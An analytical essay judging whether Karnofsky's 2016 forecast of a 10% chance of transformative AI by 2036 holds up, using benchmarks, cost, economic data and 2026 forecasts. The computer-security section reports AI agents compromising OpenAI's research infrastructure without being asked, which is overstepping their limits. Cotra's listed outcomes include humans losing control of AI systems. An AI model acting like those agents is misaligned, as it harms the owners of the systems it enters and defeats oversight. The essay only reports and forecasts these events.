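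METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could only say that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. Anthropic noted that this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To measure a horizon of 100 hours, METR would need tasks that take an expert weeks, and would have to pay experts to complete them for comparison. If the horizon kept growing tenfold a year from March, it would be about 90 hours in December, or more than two working weeks, but nobody has measured it.

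A long horizon is also less impressive than it sounds, because it only requires success half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed that often. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would then succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. And METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal, which is among the easiest kinds of work for AI.

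Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 covered a broader range of paid work and gave very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to compare AI's work with that of a human expert. They rated the best model's work as equal to or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents whole freelance projects, such as designing a product or producing an animation. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

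Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved too much since then for the 2.5% to describe AI in December 2026. The gap between the results is still informative because they cover different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks came with the necessary files and a clear description, and each required one piece of work. A freelance project involves many steps, and one bad step can make the whole project worthless. Karnofsky's jobs test is closer to freelance projects because it requires AI to do the tasks "unaided".

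Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 came closer to what the test requires. It estimated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform, based on which tasks people used Claude for, how often it succeeded and how important each task was to the job. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including those of data entry keyers and database architects, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer. A similar estimate for every occupation in the world, weighted by 2016 wages, would show whether AI passes the wage part of the test, but nobody appears to have made one.

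### Cost

The jobs test also requires AI to cost about as much as a human worker. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days, which is affordable compared with an AI researcher's salary but far more than most people in the world earn. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day, or more than $1.75 million a year.

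Most work doesn't need the most expensive models, though. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses with rising AI bills have been realizing this and moving some tasks to cheaper ones. In November, Meta released a model for repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours reads roughly 160,000 tokens, which this model could process for less than two cents. Writing costs more than reading, and long tasks require a lot of both, but the main obstacle for office work now seems to be reliability rather than price.

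### Physical work

Physical work is much further from being automated. According to World Bank data, a little over a quarter of the world's workers in 2016 were in agriculture and a little under a quarter were in industry. The rest were in services, which also include physical jobs such as driving, cooking, cleaning and nursing. AI can't do most full-time jobs unless it can also control robots that harvest crops, lay bricks and lift patients, at a cost close to local wages.

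The best results so far come from places that people have arranged to suit robots. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is an achievement outside the laboratory, but if the rate is per part, the robot gets one part in 25 wrong, and someone has to be there to correct it. Farms and building sites are also much less predictable than car factories.

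### Half of wages or most jobs?

The majority-of-jobs and half-of-wages parts of the jobs test can give different results because well-paid office work is concentrated in rich countries. In 2016, high-income countries had roughly a sixth of the world's workers but produced over 60% of world output at market exchange rates.

The table uses rounded shares of world output as a stand-in for shares of wages. Purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The last two columns are assumptions about how much work people could do entirely at a computer.

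| Countries | Share of workers | Share of wages, market exchange rates | Share of wages, purchasing power parity | Desk work's share of jobs | Desk work's share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17% | 60% | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| All others | 83% | 40% | 55% | 15% | 35% |

On these figures, AI that could do all desk work and nothing else would cover only about 21% of jobs. At market exchange rates, it would cover 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 35%, or 53% of wages, and pass the test. At purchasing power parity, it would cover about 48% and fail. Karnofsky didn't specify how to convert wages into a common currency, so the same AI could pass or fail depending on the conversion method.

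Nearly half of the world's workers are self-employed, many of them on small farms, and don't earn a wage. Leaving them out would raise the share of desk work in both columns and make the wage part easier to pass.

AI clearly fails the majority-of-jobs part. It very probably fails the half-of-wages part too. Even with wages converted at market exchange rates, AI would have to do about 94% of desk work without help to pass, and OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of the longer tasks they completed. But with better measurements, the half-of-wages part could become a close call well before robots can do much physical work.

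### Surveillance, weapons and other AI technology

AI has already changed surveillance and warfare. In 2019, Human Rights Watch documented how police in Xinjiang, China, used software to combine data from cameras, checkpoints and phones and to flag people for investigation. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves towards a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator.

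Computer security is changing especially fast. PYMNTS reports that in testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and that OpenAI let only approved security customers use it. AI agents have also broken into computer systems without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

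None of these technologies has caused a change as large as the direct test requires. Drones have changed warfare but not most people's daily lives. Surveillance might one day pass the test by making some governments almost impossible to remove, but its political effects would have to be much larger and more permanent than any seen so far.

The direct test also covers any other technology built around AI, including language models. If language models are starting to transform the world economy, they could meet the test without any new weapon or surveillance system. Whether they do depends on the same evidence needed to apply Karnofsky's broad definition.

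### Has a new industrial revolution begun?

Economic growth shows little sign that transformative AI has arrived. The world economy has been growing by about 3% a year, much as it did in the decade before the pandemic. In the United States, output per hour of work rose by between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, which is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the internet boom around 2000.

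The industrial revolution greatly raised the growth rate, but from close to zero. On the DeLong estimates that Muehlhauser used, output per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1850 and 1900 and by about 2.3% a year in the twentieth century. A comparable change today would mean growth of 20% or 30% a year, the range Cotra used in 2020. An extra percentage point of growth, even if AI caused all of it, would fall far short of that.

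AI companies themselves are growing unusually fast. The revenue of the leading ones grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. But what customers pay for AI reflects what they expect from it, and they may not know for several years whether it has made them more productive.

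Adoption by ordinary businesses has been slower. According to the Census Bureau, about 22% of American firms used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that rate, it would take more than four years for half of firms to use it. The survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so AI's share of the work must be considerably smaller in most places.

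There is some evidence that AI has affected jobs. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. The gap may exist partly because firms hired too many young people in these occupations during the pandemic, or because higher interest rates have made firms cautious. Even if AI is the main cause, it has changed who gets hired for certain office jobs, while most of the labour market looks much as it did.

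Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread over decades, like electricity, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. American factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, since they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI's eventual effects to be small, but they think safety rules, habits and the need to learn from real use will keep limiting how fast it spreads, however capable the models become.

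People who think the transition has begun put more weight on what is happening inside the AI companies. Cotra's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one. Zvi thinks the same evidence means there is little time left to prevent a catastrophe. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next twelve months, though its staff changed their minds about this several times during the investigation. If AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, the delays in one country's offices may matter much less, because later systems could do far more than those that firms are now learning to use.

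The two views conflict less about 2026 than about what comes next. AI research at one company could be going twice as fast while most firms hardly use AI. Slow economic growth is also weak evidence that a transformation hasn't begun, since British output per person grew by only a few tenths of a percent a year in the last decades of the eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution was already under way.

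Whether AI meets the broad definition therefore depends on the meaning of "precipitates". If the transition must already have happened, AI meets neither the broad definition nor the direct test. If AI need only have made a later transition practically inevitable, as Muehlhauser suggested in 2019, nobody can tell yet. For AI to meet this second reading, the research acceleration would have to continue and spread well beyond Anthropic, and METR found only a 1.4-fold increase when it included everyone's models.

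## What do forecasters now expect by 2036, and was ten percent too low?

Nobody can score Karnofsky's claim until May 2036, but if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, that would barely discredit the claim. One way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. Suppose one forecaster gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gave it 1%. If it arrives, the first wins by a factor of 10. If it doesn't, the second wins by 99/90, a factor of only 1.1. The second forecaster would have to win about 24 independent comparisons by that margin to make up for losing one by a factor of 10.

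Karnofsky's forecast is harder to score because he said "at least" 10%, which gives only a minimum. If his best guess was 10% and transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2036, his score will be worse than that of someone who said 1% by a factor of 1.1. If his best guess was 40%, his score will be worse by a factor of 1.65 if it doesn't arrive and better by a factor of 40 if it does.

The claim of "at least 10%" is correct even if the right figure was 60%, but 10% could still have been too low a minimum if the evidence supported a much higher one.

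Raising a probability from 10% to 50% moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, which takes evidence nine times as likely to appear if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. The evidence a forecaster needs now also depends on how she spread her 10% over the twenty years in 2016. If she spread it evenly, a little over half of it fell in the years that have since passed without transformative AI. She would now be at about 5%, and would need evidence about twice as likely to get back to 10%, or about 19 times as likely to reach 50%. If she put all of it in the second half of the period, she would still be at 10%, and evidence nine times as likely would be enough to reach 50%.

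### Forecasts made in 2026

The main forecasts of 2026 are for other events than Karnofsky's, so each needs some translation.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if that happens was 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though combining medians this way is approximate. If that 40% is spread evenly over the years from 2026, about 17 percentage points fall before May 2036. The definition of AGI is demanding, because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

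In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a long Turing test with expert judges, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A system could do all of that and still be unable to do half of the world's paid work. Metaculus may also attract people who expect AI soon. One LessWrong commenter thought its users came disproportionately from AI companies and groups worried about AI risk.

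Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030.

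Their simplest method starts from coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2 in August 2026. He assumed that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Starting from an uplift of only 1.2 adds about a year. Tripling the doubling time to 15 months adds three and a half years, so the forecast is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that rate largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed-up.

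Lifland and his co-authors assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so deliberate pauses would make the dates later. The group's dates are also unstable. They moved later during 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was several months earlier still.

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August 2026 the group thought the pace was 70% to 90%. Even at 65%, and allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the same transition would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, which is later than the scenario described but still before 2036.

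### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra published forecasts in January for what would happen by the end of 2026. Most were about ordinary progress, but her post on Planned Obsolescence, her blog, also gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes:

- AI research at the leading company becomes almost fully automated, so that firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%: 10%.
- One AI system achieves ambitious goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, at similar cost: 5%.
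- AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could survive and multiply if every human died: 2.5%.
- People lose control of a population of AI systems that even the US military could not destroy or bring back under control: 0.5%.

If the first forecast's 10% yearly chance of near-full automation of AI research stayed constant, the cumulative chance would reach about 67% by May 2036 (1 − 0.9^10.4). Automated AI research wouldn't pass Karnofsky's science test by itself, but Cotra thinks it could quickly lead to AI that would.

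Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She reviewed all ten in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably produce a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, she judged that AI had written a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", but was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

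At 1.4 times the expected speed, something seven years away would arrive in five. Cotra didn't think this faster pace meant she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. Her uneven results support this caution, since AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics.

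In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra called it plausible that self-sufficient AI, which could run its own mines, power stations and chip factories, would arrive within five to ten years. She went further in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, and said it was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and had a median of fifty years. AI would almost certainly pass at least one of Karnofsky's tests before becoming self-sufficient, so Cotra's probability of transformative AI by about 2036 must be above 50%, compared with the 35% she gave in 2022.

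Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI has a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

| Forecaster | Event | Stated forecast | Implied chance by May 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if so | about 17% |
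| Metaculus | First general AI system | median October 2032 | over 50% |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | about 54% |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 | about 70% |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 | about 78% |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 | over 90% |
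| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | more likely than not within ten years | over 50% |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | under 10% within twenty years | under 10% |

The figures for Lifland and Halstead are based on the assumption that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Neither Karnofsky nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a new probability for 2036 this year.

### How much of the spread is about definitions?

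Alexander's forecasts vary considerably with the definition used. He separately estimated the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than three years and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten.

Treating the two delays as independent gives a rough combined estimate. If capable AI exists by the end of 2027, which he puts at 25%, firms have a little over eight years to adopt it, and his figures imply about a 44% chance that they do so in time. If it arrives between 2028 and 2034, which he also puts at 25%, firms have about five years on average, and the chance is about 32%. These two cases contribute about 11% and 8%, for a total of about 19%, and later arrivals add very little. His estimates therefore imply about a 54% chance by 2036 if the test is what AI can do, but about 20% if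 AI must already be doing half of the work. In the future he considers most likely, economic growth takes off only in the late 2030s or early 2040s, after Karnofsky's window closes.

Forecasts can vary more between people using the same definition than between one person's definitions. Alexander's odds differ by a factor of nearly five between two definitions, while Cotra's and Lee's odds of self-sufficient AI differ by a factor of at least nine. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same definition and the same model, but the dates by which they are 90% confident of an Automated Coder are 40 years apart.

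Part of the disagreement is about how much AI will speed up the research that improves it. Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows whether progress might accelerate enormously or stall when researchers have far more AI talent than computers to test its ideas. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because he doesn't fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow improvements in algorithms. He expects such a shortage around 2028.

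Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would take a little over 13 years to make 100 million, which is too late for 2036. If they tripled their output every year, they would take about nine years. Both calculations assume that the robots keep working. Lee thinks durability is a serious problem, because a robot that needs factory repairs every week would be useless to most businesses.

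Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory running. Cotra answers that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on such work, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee is cautious because of his experience with a simpler machine, the sidewalk delivery robot, which he wrote six years before the interview seemed about to spread everywhere. These robots are still uncommon, though the company he visited has grown a great deal.

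### Were the funder's timelines too long?

On 20 December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited Open Philanthropy's staff and friends to correct a criticism he had been making in private. He argued that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI much too late and had greatly underestimated the risk of catastrophe. He believed that it made funding decisions based on these views and promoted them at the expense of better ones. His main example was Cotra's 2020 median forecast, which was thirty years away. He recalled staff telling him in person that her report reflected the views that would determine whether his own institute, MIRI, got money.

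Yudkowsky also recalled that the leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky's published forecasts fit this. In 2021 he gave AI an even chance of arriving by about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's date. A reply in the LessWrong thread, apparently by Karnofsky, cites a post as the best public account of his thinking in November 2021 and for several years before.

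Yudkowsky didn't accept the 10% floor as a defence. He compared it to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking steamship telling everyone that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. The passenger's calm makes it harder for others to get people into the lifeboats. The comparison explains how a low-sounding number could do harm, but it assumes that the ship is sinking, which the two sides dispute.

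Several people replied that Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong number. One reply in his LessWrong thread quotes Karnofsky's 2016 statement that his view of the next twenty years was important to prioritising AI so highly. The commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was for scenarios in which AI came sooner and was more dangerous than in the view Yudkowsky attributed to it. Many staff had thought they could do more good in those scenarios.

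For example, suppose a funder accepts Cotra's 2020 estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a grant does ten times as much good if it arrives by then, because other people will have had less time to prepare. The early scenarios contribute 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value and the later ones 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Nearly two-thirds of the value therefore comes from arrival by 2036, even though the funder thinks that is unlikely.

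In another reply, someone who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy supported agreed that a median of about 30 years fairly described the organisation's view around 2020, but thought it made little difference to technical grants. Open Philanthropy staff had once refused to tell this person what they believed, because they didn't want grantees to copy their views.

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) said that whether the median was 2050 or 2032 would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. The organisation was therefore running projects that could convince it of much shorter timelines. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a long median had practical consequences, but counts against his suggestion that the funder was comfortable with it. The median probably mattered most for how quickly to spend money and whether to support work that takes decades to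 pay off.

### Social pressure and private views

Yudkowsky said that only opinions from before ChatGPT counted. He argued that people who expected AI soon got contemptuous looks until then. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on views that the people it cared about would tolerate. He also said that it ran a contest for criticism of its views and gave all the prize money to entrants who argued for longer timelines and lower risk.

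One commenter's recollection partly supports this. The commenter recalled that at a private event in 2018, about two people close to the funder said they took short timelines seriously but wanted their audience to keep this confidential. They feared that saying so openly would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. If this recollection is accurate, public statements may have understated what the funder's circle believed, though not for the reason Yudkowsky suspected.

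The history of Davidson's report on takeoff speeds counts against his explanation. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who worked on its model said the basic argument had been in place since at least December 2021. Open Philanthropy's researchers also made bolder forecasts than many outsiders. In 2020, Cotra projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to a reply in the thread, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

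The best evidence that informed people near Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner is a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the philosopher Toby Ord asked staff to draw curves showing when they expected AGI. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight people gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, so the group's average probability was at least 37.5%, even if the other two gave it zero. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time.

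Eight people who had chosen to work on the future of humanity are hardly a representative sample, and one of the dates they gave has already passed. But they made their estimates only a year after Karnofsky's post, with much the same public evidence. Their average was several times his floor, so "at least 10%" would have seemed oddly weak to someone who asked them in 2017.

It is too early to decide whose timelines were better. One commenter compared Cotra's dates with Yudkowsky's, taking 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's implied median. In 2017, Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet, not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would look better if AI that could destroy humanity and run the economy arrived before 2037, and gave such AI about a 55% chance of arriving before then. Yudkowsky replied that he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that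 her timelines were too long.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, still considered 2050 a reasonable median for the tenfold acceleration in growth that Cotra had been forecasting, though his own median was about 2045. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who gave it a 40% chance will have assigned only 2.7 times as much probability to the outcome as Cotra, who gave it 15%. If it doesn't, Cotra will have assigned 1.4 times as much probability to the outcome as that person.

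### Could ten percent still be too high?

The case for a figure below ten percent is strongest if transformative AI has to show up in economic statistics by 2036. Cotra's 2020 report noted that most economists thought even 6% annual world growth implausible this century, while she was forecasting 20% to 30%. An economist who agrees with the majority could reasonably put the chance of 20% to 30% growth by 2036 at 1% or less.

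Karnofsky's detailed definition makes it harder to argue that transformative AI is unlikely, because AI could pass the jobs test before firms adopt it. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is very unlikely by 2036, but mainly because it would need robots, factories and repairs. Cotra reminded him that he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. AI with those abilities might pass the science test, or do enough office work to account for half of the world's wages. Lee could therefore give transformative AI more than a 10% chance without contradicting himself.

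A sceptic could also argue that the chance has shrunk because part of the twenty years has passed. If the original 10% was spread evenly over the window, 5% is left for the remaining years. Progress since 2016 would bring that back to about 10% if it was twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. To reject this, the sceptic would have to believe that AI would be almost as likely to write most of a leading company's code and solve olympiad problems if the technology were going to stall. That belief is coherent, since machines mastered chess without becoming useful for much else. But today's models already help to develop their successors, which chess programs didn't do.

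### Did "at least 10%" tell readers enough?

A lower bound works well for a decision that depends on a threshold. If a funder would prioritise AI risk at any probability above 5%, and the probability is at least 10%, a more exact estimate wouldn't change the decision. Karnofsky was making roughly that kind of decision in 2016.

A floor of 10% is less useful for deciding how much to spend, and how soon. A funder with $1 billion for AI safety might want to spend a share by 2036 equal to the chance that transformative AI arrives by then. It would spend $100 million if that chance were 10% and $500 million if it were 50%, and both plans are consistent with Karnofsky's claim. His two grades of robustness showed how firmly he held the floor, but not how far above it the true figure might be.

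People also tend to read a minimum as a best guess. When Yudkowsky had an imaginary defender state the claim, it became "10% AGI probability by 2036", which drops "at least" and replaces transformative AI with AGI, a stricter condition. In 2016 even 10% would have struck many people as high, and one person who replied to Yudkowsky credits Open Philanthropy with acting on the possibility when most of the world assumed that AGI was a long way off. Ten years later, 10% can seem complacently low.

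Karnofsky could have avoided some of this by adding a central estimate or an upper limit. Lifland and his co-authors each give dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and Lifland's dates for an Automated Coder run from 2027 to 2070. Karnofsky might have found numbers like that hard to defend in 2016, when he had no formal model, but he could have said whether he would be surprised to learn that the right figure was 40%.
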